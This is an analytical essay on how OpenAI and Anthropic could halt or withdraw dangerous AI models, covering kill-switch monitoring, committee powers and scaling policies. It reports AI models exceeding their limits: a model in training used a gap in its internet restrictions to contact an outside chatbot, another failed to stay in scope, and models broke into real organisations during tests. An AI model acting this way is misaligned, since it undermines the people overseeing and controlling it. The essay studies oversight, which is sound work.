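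The September pause began with a delay in stopping a training run. On 20 September, a research model in training used a gap in its internet restrictions to contact an outside chatbot. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically. Somebody shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI described "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", so the staff lacked a clear decision as well as a working automatic stop.

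OpenAI then paused some training, evaluation and other operation of its most capable models where tools such as web access were involved. The pause has since ended. It lasted 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

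In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Each job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once Control Room has recorded a job as terminated, it denies the job's further requests. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) gives 35 seconds as the longest delay between the instruction to stop and the end of the model's output. If Control Room itself fails, research models stop producing output, whereas a released model keeps running by default.

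Control Room also changes who can order a stop. The Insider reports that a monitoring model watches each frontier model in training and can send the stop command itself, without an executive. The 35 seconds start only after the decision to intervene, so the system removes September's confusion only where OpenAI lets the monitor stop a model without human approval.

None of this applies directly to the models that customers use. According to Raj, OpenAI says its customer-facing servers are more centralised and already have systems for taking models down. The company hasn't explained who may use those systems without asking permission.

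The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra was a release decision. OpenAI confirmed in November that it was holding the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. In September, Reuters had relayed a Wall Street Journal report that, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI went without a new product, but its existing customers kept the models they had. It is again unclear who made the decision.

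### The decision to resume

These stops halted much of OpenAI's model development for two weeks in August and the training of its most capable models for 11 days in September. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. Executives who cared only about speed would probably not have accepted these delays and the added overhead.

Outside pressure may explain some of it. By the time OpenAI realised its models were behind the July break-in, Hugging Face had already made the attack public and reported it to law enforcement. Weeks earlier, when only OpenAI's responders knew of suspicious activity in the evaluation, they had advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. The September pause is better evidence that management will act on an internal warning, because OpenAI's own monitor found the problem. But by then the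 company was under close scrutiny.

The argument that executives can be left to supervise themselves is hardest to defend in the case of Astra. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it designated Astra Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September without having done so. Not For Private Gain objects that the company was improvising its safeguards "at the moment of need".

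OpenAI can answer that the framework requires it to specify safeguards before development continues, and that it specified them. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the designation, has a section on the safeguards that Critical capabilities require. The framework doesn't specify where such standards must appear or who outside management must approve them. So even on the reading most favourable to OpenAI, its executives met a standard that they wrote themselves during the weeks when they needed to meet it.

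The OpenAI executives who withdrew a deployed model could also decide what had to change, judge whether it had changed, and put the model back online. They would make these decisions while the company lost customers every day the model stayed offline. The Safety Advisory Group could advise them to wait, but they appoint its members and don't have to follow its advice.

OpenAI has since introduced a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it reaches customers. In its November account, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG. This could be loose wording, since the April 2025 text makes the group responsible for reviewing every deployment within its scope. If OpenAI chose "may" deliberately, the SAG's review is now optional, as its advice already was.

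## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's executives can ignore the Safety Advisory Group, but not the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The SSC, which is made up of directors of the OpenAI nonprofit, can require the company to hold back a model that its executives want to release. It is less clear whether the committee can make the company withdraw a model that customers already use.

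### From recommending to delaying

When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee on 28 May 2024, its only power was to make recommendations to the full board. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a member, so he helped advise the directors who were supposed to supervise him. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, led the committee. The other members were two directors, Adam D'Angelo of Quora and Nicole Seligman, once Sony's general counsel, and five senior employees. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June, and Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined later.

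The committee spent its first 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety practices. On 16 September 2024 OpenAI adopted the committee's recommendations and made it an "independent" oversight committee chaired by Kolter. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reported that Altman had left the committee. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members, none of whom were employees.

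The committee also gained the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. OpenAI wrote that the committee would exercise this oversight "along with the full board", which left it unclear whether the committee could delay a model by itself. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) named only the committee as having this authority.

In the only part of the 2024 announcement about models already in use, OpenAI said the committee would receive reports of "ongoing post-release monitoring". Members might learn from these reports that a deployed model had a problem, but OpenAI did not say what they could do about it.

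### The nonprofit and the company

In October 2025 OpenAI restructured its commercial arm as a public benefit corporation. It had first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed it to change the plan. State attorneys general supervise charities on behalf of the people those charities exist to help, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Both attorneys general agreed not to object in return for commitments from OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains these commitments, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarizes them.

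The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns a special class of shares in the company, OpenAI Group PBC. These shares give the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The company's directors supervise the chief executive.

The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board, not the company's. Its chair cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees as a nonvoting observer. He receives the information that the company's directors regularly get, plus any other information they get about safety and security.

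The Foundation therefore has two ways to act on a dangerous model. The committee can require the company to reduce the risk, or the Foundation's board can replace the company's directors with people who will order a withdrawal. Replacing directors would be a slow way to respond to Saturday's alert, though the threat of replacement might make the existing directors more cooperative.

Other shareholders can also remove the company's directors. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), this takes a two-thirds vote, and they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation owned 26 per cent of the company when the restructuring closed. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation is opposed, removing a director would take about 90 per cent of the remaining votes.

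OpenAI's directors also have a narrower duty than directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation. On safety and security issues, the certificate of incorporation requires them to consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. The same rule applies to the committee's members, so they may not keep a dangerous model online merely because withdrawing it would cost the company money.

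Directors could still argue that withdrawing a model would damage the mission, for instance because hospitals might depend on it. They might also claim that lost revenue would let a less careful competitor take the lead, which would turn a financial concern into a safety argument. The rule forbids directors to put profit first, but it can't prevent them from believing that OpenAI's interests match humanity's.

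### Whether "release" covers a model already in use

The California memorandum lets the committee order OpenAI to reduce a risk, by steps "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". The committee can do this even when a model meets the thresholds that OpenAI itself has set for a release. Delaware secured almost the same wording.

On a narrow reading, the committee can halt a release only before launch, because in ordinary speech a company releases a model once. The reference to thresholds that would "permit release" fits this reading, since a company asks permission before a launch. So does the committee's original authority to delay releases. Outsiders have mostly understood the power this way. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) described it as a power to stop the release of a new product, and the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, wrote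 that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models.

The phrase "up to and including" is also evidence against the committee having the power to withdraw a deployed model. It usually introduces the most drastic item on a scale, in this case halting a release, and taking a model away from millions of users is more drastic than postponing a launch.

But the committee's basic authority is to require "mitigation measures", and the memorandum doesn't limit these to the period before launch. OpenAI also provides a hosted model anew with each request, so one could describe its release as continuing until the company stops answering. Not For Private Gain usually refers to halting releases, but in one place it describes the committee's power as stopping "model deployment".

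The attorneys general wanted the agreements to put safety ahead of profit throughout OpenAI, which supports the wider reading that the committee's power extends to deployed models. It would be strange if the committee could block a model's release on suspicion of danger but could not withdraw the model after its members had seen evidence of that danger.

The narrow reading fits the wording better, but the wide one better fits what the attorneys general were trying to achieve. A court might have to choose between them if the company ever refused to comply. Under the memorandum, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, which would be little help if a model had to be withdrawn within days.

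Milder measures are easier to justify. In the Saturday case, the committee could probably require OpenAI to block all answers about culturing pathogens, or to switch off the feature that made the advice possible. Both are mitigation measures and less drastic than halting a release. The committee could in principle add restrictions until the model was nearly useless, which makes it harder to argue that it could never require a full withdrawal.

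A power over releases might not cover a model that only OpenAI's employees use, because the company may never release it.

### Oversight of "deployment" and an unpublished contract

The committee's other main authority, which is broader, is to oversee and review OpenAI's safety and security processes "with respect to model development and deployment". Deployment continues for as long as people use a model, so OpenAI's executives would have difficulty arguing that a deployed model is outside the committee's oversight. The phrase isn't limited to use by customers, so it can also cover use by employees.

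On its own, however, this oversight authority only lets members ask how OpenAI monitors a deployed model and criticise the answer. To make the company act, they need either the power to require mitigation or the contract that OpenAI promised alongside it.

Under that promise, the company and the Foundation sign an agreement giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. The contract matters because the committee belongs to a separate legal entity, and the company's employees don't normally take instructions from another organisation's directors. OpenAI must give the California Attorney General a copy of the agreement, but it has published neither the agreement nor the resolution of 15 September 2024 in which the nonprofit's directors set out the committee's authority. Not For Private Gain asked for that resolution in November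 2025 and again in September 2026.

Outsiders don't know what the contract contains. Its scope must be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", and the practice OpenAI had publicly described was reviewing launches. If the contract follows that practice closely, the company needs the committee's approval to release a model but not to keep it online.

The contract might also cover changes to a deployed model, such as a new feature or a higher limit on customers' requests. The committee could then block these changes, but the existing version would keep running. The approval right would let the committee withdraw a model only if the contract allowed it to revoke its approval, or made approval expire unless the committee renewed it.

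Even a limited mandate could matter after a withdrawal, because executives might need the committee's approval before restoring the model. That would give people outside management a say in whether the model returns.

The word "effective" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the company must obtain the committee's formal approval, or only that in practice the company doesn't proceed when the committee objects. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not explained which actions it regards as "relating to safety and security". An executive who classified a fault as a product quality issue might conclude that the committee's approval was unnecessary.

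The agreements make it difficult for OpenAI to weaken the committee unnoticed. The Foundation must notify the California Attorney General before any material change to the committee's authority, and must promptly hand over material amendments to the contract. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could, in principle, also intervene if the committee let a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons. Such a case would take far too long to help in an emergency, but committee members may be more willing to act if they expect to have to explain themselves to a regulator afterward.

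### Kolter's testimony

The best evidence of how the committee uses its authority is Kolter's testimony on 12 May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*. According to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, its members had asked for information or more data before their final review, which had also ended up delaying a model. He said there had been no pushback when the committee used its authority.

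Kolter chairs the committee and was testifying in a trial where OpenAI was defending its governance, so he had a reason to present the committee's work favourably. But he was under oath, and his claim was modest. He used the hedged phrase "sort of formally" when describing the committee's power, and he did not say that it had prevented a disaster.

Kolter's evidence answers at least part of a criticism that a man named Weissman made in The Philadelphia Inquirer in October 2025. Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The two delays are some evidence that the nonprofit affects what the business does, but they don't show that it can overcome resistance, since by Kolter's account it met none. Perhaps the executives complied because they knew the committee could compel them, or perhaps they agreed that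 the models weren't ready. The public can't tell which, because it doesn't know which models OpenAI delayed, for how long, or why.

Both formal requests concerned delays, and the committee is not known to have ordered OpenAI to withdraw a deployed model. The informal delays would be hardest to repeat with a deployed model, because customers would keep using it while the company prepared its answer.

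### Part-time members who depend on the company

Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman were the committee's members in September 2024, and Inside Philanthropy still listed D'Angelo in August 2026. Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human intentions until 2021, joined in September 2026. If nobody else has joined or left, the committee has five members. Kolter also directs a university department, and D'Angelo also runs a company.

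None of OpenAI's public documents sets a deadline for telling committee members about a fault in a deployed model, or allows a single member to order a stop. If the committee follows the default voting rule for a Delaware board, three members would form a quorum and two of them could approve a decision. They could do this by phone within an hour if someone called them. But OpenAI's leadership briefs the committee on safety evaluations, and an executive who wants to keep the model online has little reason to alert members quickly.

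Having its own staff would help the committee investigate independently. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation has anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly for grantmaking and general operations, and by early September it still had no chief executive. Part-time directors therefore have to judge the work of thousands of employees largely from what those employees tell them.

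Taylor, who chairs both boards and also testified in May, came closest to replying publicly. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he said it did not, called it a "grantmaking organization", and said that the company does AI research and "ensures safety". This division of labour is reasonable, because the people who build a model know it best and the nonprofit needn't repeat their research. But his answer is less satisfactory as an account of oversight, because the committee exists in case the company gets safety wrong and needs enough expertise to notice when that happens.

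The committee can get staff through the Foundation. Under the California memorandum, OpenAI must provide the Foundation with the staff and services it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. If the committee lacks staff, either the Foundation hasn't asked for them or the arrangement isn't working as written. OpenAI may also have assigned employees to help the committee without announcing it. Employees lent by the company would still have to consider what their managers might think of their advice.

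### Nearly the same people on both boards

In early September 2026, all but one of the Foundation's ten directors also sat on the company's board, the exception being Kolter. The Foundation's power to replace the company's directors is therefore held mostly by those same directors, who would have to vote to remove themselves or close colleagues. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties. This may remind them which role they are in, but it doesn't provide an independent review of their decisions.

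According to Not For Private Gain, six of the ten also had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo's Quora is a major customer. David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY, who joined both boards in July, also lead companies that buy from OpenAI. Withdrawing a model could therefore immediately disrupt several directors' businesses.

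The committee is better placed than the full board. Only one of its five members, D'Angelo, is on that list of six, and Kolter and Christiano don't sit on the company's board. Altman has no vote on the committee. Two members who wanted a withdrawal would need only one more vote for a majority, whereas on the full board they would face the chief executive and several of his customers.

The Foundation's wealth creates another conflict of interest, even for directors with no outside ties. Its stake in the company was worth close to $200 billion in September 2026, and the Foundation has the right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this reward for rapid growth could bias the committee's decisions about deploying models. The Foundation would use the money for charity, so a member could try to protect it without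 feeling selfish. The duty to consider only the mission doesn't clearly resolve this conflict, because paying for medical research might seem to serve the mission too.

### The Hugging Face incident

The public doesn't know what the committee did before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. OpenAI has said the committee would oversee its investigation of the attack. But according to Not For Private Gain, the company hasn't disclosed whether anyone told the committee about earlier failures to confine OpenAI's agents. Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents by mid-September, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of its approach to safety, according to InternetUA.

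If the committee heard nothing, the company's reports to it were inadequate. If it heard and decided that the tests could continue, its members misjudged the danger or trusted the wrong people. Or they may have asked for changes that came too late. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, so OpenAI's silence about the committee's role makes it hard to know what to fix.

The incident happened during an evaluation, so the committee had no release to halt, but its oversight of "development" did apply. Under a narrow interpretation of its powers, the committee could have questioned the company's conduct but perhaps not stopped it.

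### A new member and a planned share sale

The agreements gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director who served only on the Foundation's board. On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment to its board and to the committee. He will attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, which Kolter may also do.

Christiano's appointment meets Delaware's condition, which requires two directors who don't sit on the company's board. California's wording differs slightly, calling for "at least one current NFP director" besides the committee's chair ("NFP" is the nonprofit). If "current" refers to October 2025, a newcomer wouldn't count, and one of the existing directors would have had to leave the company's board. It seems unlikely that anyone would insist on this, since Christiano provides the independence the condition was meant to secure.

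In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three, while stressing that these numbers were subjective. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make that risk acceptable. He also wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that he was encouraged by how seriously the committee's other members took the problem. His expertise should make the committee harder to mislead. But he is another part-time member, because he remains an adviser to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from all matters concerning OpenAI.

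The company must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, so the first report was due around the end of October 2026. OpenAI had not published one by early September 2026. The memorandum doesn't require the report to cover the committee. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to explain when the committee has delayed models or required other mitigation, and how the company informs the committee of incidents.

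OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that Vélez and Vince joined the boards as OpenAI considered listing in 2027. In August, OpenAI's finance chief told employees that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. A listing would not by itself cancel the committee's contract or the Foundation's special shares, but Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both will survive.

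Selling new shares would shrink the Foundation's stake and make it easier for other shareholders to remove directors. If the stake fell from 26 to 10 per cent, removing a director over the Foundation's objection would take about 74 per cent of the remaining votes instead of 90. Shareholders angry about a withdrawn model could then dismiss up to three of the company's nine directors within a year. But they couldn't remove anyone from the committee, because its members hold their seats through the nonprofit. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman could lose their company board seats and still vote to keep the model offline, if the committee has that power.

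## Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer

At Anthropic, the chief executive and one member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), decide together, whereas the OpenAI staff who assess a model's risks can only advise their chief executive. Anthropic's arrangement comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and appears to be the current version.

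### How a Risk Report leads to a decision

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the dangers its models pose, its protections against them, and its reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the remaining risk. The company's experts write a draft, and other employees look for weak methods and missing evidence. Anthropic usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The report and the criticism then go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Together they make "the ultimate determination" about whether the risk assessment is adequate and about any plans for deployment or development that follow from it.

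After deciding, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer promptly send their decision, the report and the employees' criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of the board. Both normally just receive this material, but they must approve a report that relies heavily on comparisons with other developers' risks. Including the criticism is sensible because it lets directors see what the staff disputed without relying on the chief executive's account. At least 200 employees also see the complete report. Until July, every employee with regular clearance did, but Anthropic decided that some of the information might be too sensitive to share so widely.

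A Risk Report covers every publicly available model, so Amodei and the RSO, unlike their counterparts at OpenAI, must regularly consider models that are already deployed. They could conclude from a report that a model should go offline. The reports also cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, including any that do large-scale research without human involvement.

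Refusing to approve a Risk Report, however, would only hold up the report while customers went on using the model.

New models don't have to wait for the next Risk Report. According to Sharma, the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale describes a separate process in which a team analyses each model before release to see how much it could help cyberattackers. The company then decides case by case whether to delay the model, restrict access to it or keep it from general use.

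### What the RSO can do

The RSO is "a designated member of staff" responsible for carrying out the policy, with six listed duties:

- proposing changes to the policy
- approving "relevant model development or deployment decisions"
- checking that major contracts are consistent with the policy
- overseeing its implementation, including whether the work has enough resources
- handling reports of possible violations
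- deciding how to interpret and apply the policy

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish was Responsible Scaling Officer until October 2024, when Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, took over. A co-founder can probably contradict Amodei more freely than an ordinary employee could, but he has also worked with Amodei for many years and has a stake in the company's success.

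The RSO is likely to be well informed. Holden Karnofsky, who advised the RSO and led the 2026 rewrite of the policy, says the RSO takes part in many decisions that could make the models easier to misuse and regularly meets people from different departments. The RSO would therefore probably hear about a failing safeguard long before the board did.

The policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the RSO and the chief executive. It gives neither a tie-breaking vote and doesn't send the dispute to the board. Since the report goes to both for approval, presumably both must agree, which would let either block a release. Sharma asks a similar question about disagreements among management, the board and the trust, and argues that a chief executive should not be able to "proceed first and explain later".

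The policy also does not specify who appoints the RSO, who can dismiss them, or to whom they report. Employees must be able to report violations to "at least one executive who does not report to the RSO", so Anthropic evidently expected that some executives might report to the RSO. This suggests that the post is senior, but not that it is independent. A chief executive normally has authority over the company's staff, and an RSO who blocked an important release would have no written protection against dismissal.

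The RSO's clearest power to act alone concerns redacted Risk Reports. If the RSO judges that the public version of a report omits information an outside safety researcher would need, Anthropic must treat the report as "significantly redacted", and an outside reviewer must examine it if it covers a sufficiently capable model. The chief executive, the board and the trust can each make the same judgement, and none of them can overrule another's. The RSO has no comparable power to order a model offline.

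### The Saturday case between reports

Suppose the model that gave advice on culturing a pathogen belongs to Anthropic, and the next Risk Report is ten weeks away. The policy has no procedure for urgent withdrawal. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. A few dozen alarming conversations with an existing model trigger neither duty.

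Anthropic promises to keep its protections in line with what a Risk Report describes, "or track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". So if the filter against biological weapons advice stopped working, the company could comply by recording the failure and discussing it in the next report. The company should also make a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk, but this standard doesn't apply to temporary changes. The wording seems designed for ordinary adjustments to safeguards rather than emergencies.

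In October 2024, on its page of updates to the policy, Anthropic described non-binding plans for responding to new ways of getting past a model's protections. Staff would start to patch the weakness. If they couldn't do so immediately, they would change the model's instructions to reinforce its safety limits and pass difficult cases to human reviewers. These steps might well be enough on the Saturday, and they are much faster than convening a board, but the plan has no further step if they fail.

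The RSO could still telephone Amodei, who can order a withdrawal under his ordinary authority to run the company. If Amodei can't be reached, the RSO might argue that the duty to interpret and apply the policy includes taking the model offline. An engineer who knew the RSO as one of the company's founders might comply, but the RSO would be relying on practical authority, because the policy doesn't clearly grant this power.

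### From a promise to pause to conditional commitments

The policy used to be stricter. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. It also said that if Anthropic found that a deployed model needed stronger safeguards and could not reduce the risk adequately in the meantime, the company would withdraw the model and substitute a less capable one. Version 3.4 has no equivalent of this rollback rule, which is an exception to Perez's conclusion that none of the main frameworks provided for halting a running model.

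Anthropic's older commitments included an "escape clause", which Williams and Freund trace through the policy's versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 the clause applied only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund conclude that the commitments were always conditional in principle, although many readers took the promise to pause as binding and Anthropic did not correct them.

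Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise. Anthropic kept some commitments that apply regardless of what its competitors do, mainly to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons and to publish Risk Reports and safety goals. It turned the more demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

The current policy commits Anthropic to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence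 that every competitor with a highly capable model can make such an argument. It must then match their safety and delay until it does.

Anthropic has promised to wait if it is far ahead or if all its serious competitors are careful. The promise does not cover a close race with at least one careless competitor, when the pressure to keep a dangerous model online would be greatest.

In April, after readers asked for clarification, Anthropic stated in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. In the current text, it goes slightly further, saying it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer even when neither commitment applies. Pausing deployment could include withdrawing a model from customers. This is the part of the policy closest to the Saturday case, but it obliges Anthropic only to consider a pause.

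### Anthropic reaches its own threshold

The conditional commitments became more than hypothetical in November 2026. The threshold for automated AI research is roughly the point at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic counts it as met if it observes or expects that doubling, provided that automation plausibly explains much of it and further acceleration seems likely. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus on 10 November that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this.

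Anthropic gave METR, an outside reviewer, a private version of its August Risk Report and other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months after the date of the models it assessed. A review published this late can correct the company's reasoning, but it is far too slow to help decide whether a deployed model should stay online.

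Meeting the threshold doesn't seem to require Anthropic to stop anything. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei says leading US companies are often only a few months apart. If so, Anthropic can hardly have clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The other commitment would apply only if Anthropic had strong evidence about the safety of every relevant competitor. That leaves a set of plans, including more ambitious security research, detailed records of Anthropic's AI development, systematic testing of its models' behaviour, and external review of its Risk Reports.

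### Whether the old promise was worth keeping

Anthropic (2026) defended the February rewrite as a response to a collective-action problem. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that tests had proved too ambiguous to persuade others of the danger, that the US government had come to favour competitiveness over safety rules, and that a single company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting a model against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

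Critics answer that if Anthropic could delete the commitment to pause once it became expensive, the commitment never bound the company, and pausing always depended on whether the leadership wanted to. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

Karnofsky defended the rewrite by arguing that the policy was always going to change fundamentally, and he wished the original had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment. He thought the old rules had also distorted the company's judgement, because staff would have a strong reason to conclude that a model hadn't crossed a threshold if declaring that it had meant stopping work for years. He believed a lone pause would make Anthropic look alarmist while its competitors raised money and recruited. He accepted that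 pausing alone might sometimes be right, but didn't trust himself to define those circumstances in advance. Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is married to its president, so he has an interest in the outcome, though his point about distorted assessments doesn't depend on trusting him.

Williams and Freund largely accept this defence. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. But they also point out that under the old policy, releasing a model without the promised safeguards would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps a regulator. A Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the danger unacceptable and still justifies deployment won't provoke the same reaction.

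The collective-action argument is much stronger for a long pause in development than for withdrawing one faulty model. Anthropic would not fall behind its competitors by replacing a model with its predecessor for a weekend, and its researchers could keep working. The argument has some force if competitors' models give the same dangerous advice, because users could switch to them. But in the Saturday case the fault may well be specific to one model. Anthropic could have dropped its promise to pause development and kept a narrower one to take a deployed model offline when its safeguards fail.

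Anthropic can't change the policy quite as freely as the critics suggest. The chief executive and the RSO propose changes, but the board must approve them after consulting the trust, and the company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. At OpenAI, the executives decide on changes themselves. Even with these requirements, Anthropic amended version 3.0 four times in less than five months. Some of those amendments gave outsiders more access or the trust more power.

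### Reporting a violation

An employee who thinks Amodei or the RSO has broken the policy can report it, anonymously or by name. Staff must have a choice of recipients, including the RSO and an executive outside the RSO's chain of command. If the report is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member. The policy has no matching rule for reports about the chief executive.

When someone reports a possible violation, Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any violation it confirms, keep a record and protect the person who reported it from retaliation. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company couldn't substantiate. If a confirmed violation involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must notify the board promptly and may tell the public. In March 2026 it published revised rules that added reporting channels and a way for employees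 to ask informally whether something might be a violation. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

Staff could use this channel to tell the board about a problem that management wanted to hide, such as a safeguard that existed only on paper. It is less useful to an engineer who believes a deployed model is dangerous and Amodei is wrong to keep it online. The policy doesn't require a withdrawal, so his decision may not violate it, and the board might first read about the dispute in the next quarterly update.

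The compliance lapses Anthropic has disclosed are fairly minor. In 2024 it listed several, including a round of evaluations that finished three days late and tests that lacked some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that they all posed minimal risk. It also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that the shorter deadline led to rushed work. An outside firm now reviews compliance about once a year, but it checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether the decisions were good.

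### What management halted in 2026

On 31 August 2026, Anthropic announced in the post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Management was evidently willing to interrupt its own research, but neither measure withdrew a product from customers.

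Its judgement of the break-ins was less reassuring. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list of criticisms by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin. According to Calvin, Anthropic told Congress that misconfiguration explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did, and later backed away from that claim. A company deciding whether to restart a halted system must make the same kind of judgement about what went wrong. Amodei answered Calvin with a list of choices that had lost Anthropic money or goodwill, including very strict filtering of biology questions and a delay to its Mythos model. Thezvi agreed about the losses, but thought that in several cases other legitimate considerations had compelled the company to act as it did.

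In November Amodei announced another delay, moving the start of training for Anthropic's next frontier model from November to January. He also said that Anthropic would move more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Mathur reports that Amodei considered a delay of at least six weeks substantial, given how close the leading companies are. The delay shows that management will give up some time for safety without an immediate scandal, but customers again kept every model they already had.

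Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. He was writing about the technology as a whole, so his view is compatible with switching off one faulty model. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 in June to comply with a government order, so the known withdrawal doesn't show whether he would switch off a model by choice.

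## Anthropic's board, Long-Term Benefit Trust and founder shares

If Dario Amodei refused to withdraw a dangerous model, Anthropic's board could order him to. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of outsiders who are meant to have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic's seven co-founders control the vote for the other three.

Anthropic described this arrangement in the prospectus for its first public share sale, which it filed on 26 October 2026. It amended the prospectus on 2 November and again on 10 November. The first amendment largely filled in missing financial figures, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. The shares began trading on 19 November.

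### Five classes of shares

In most companies, the people who own the business also elect its directors. Anthropic has separated the two by issuing five classes of shares.

| Class | Holder | What it votes on | Share in the company's value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and other insiders | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the votes | Yes |
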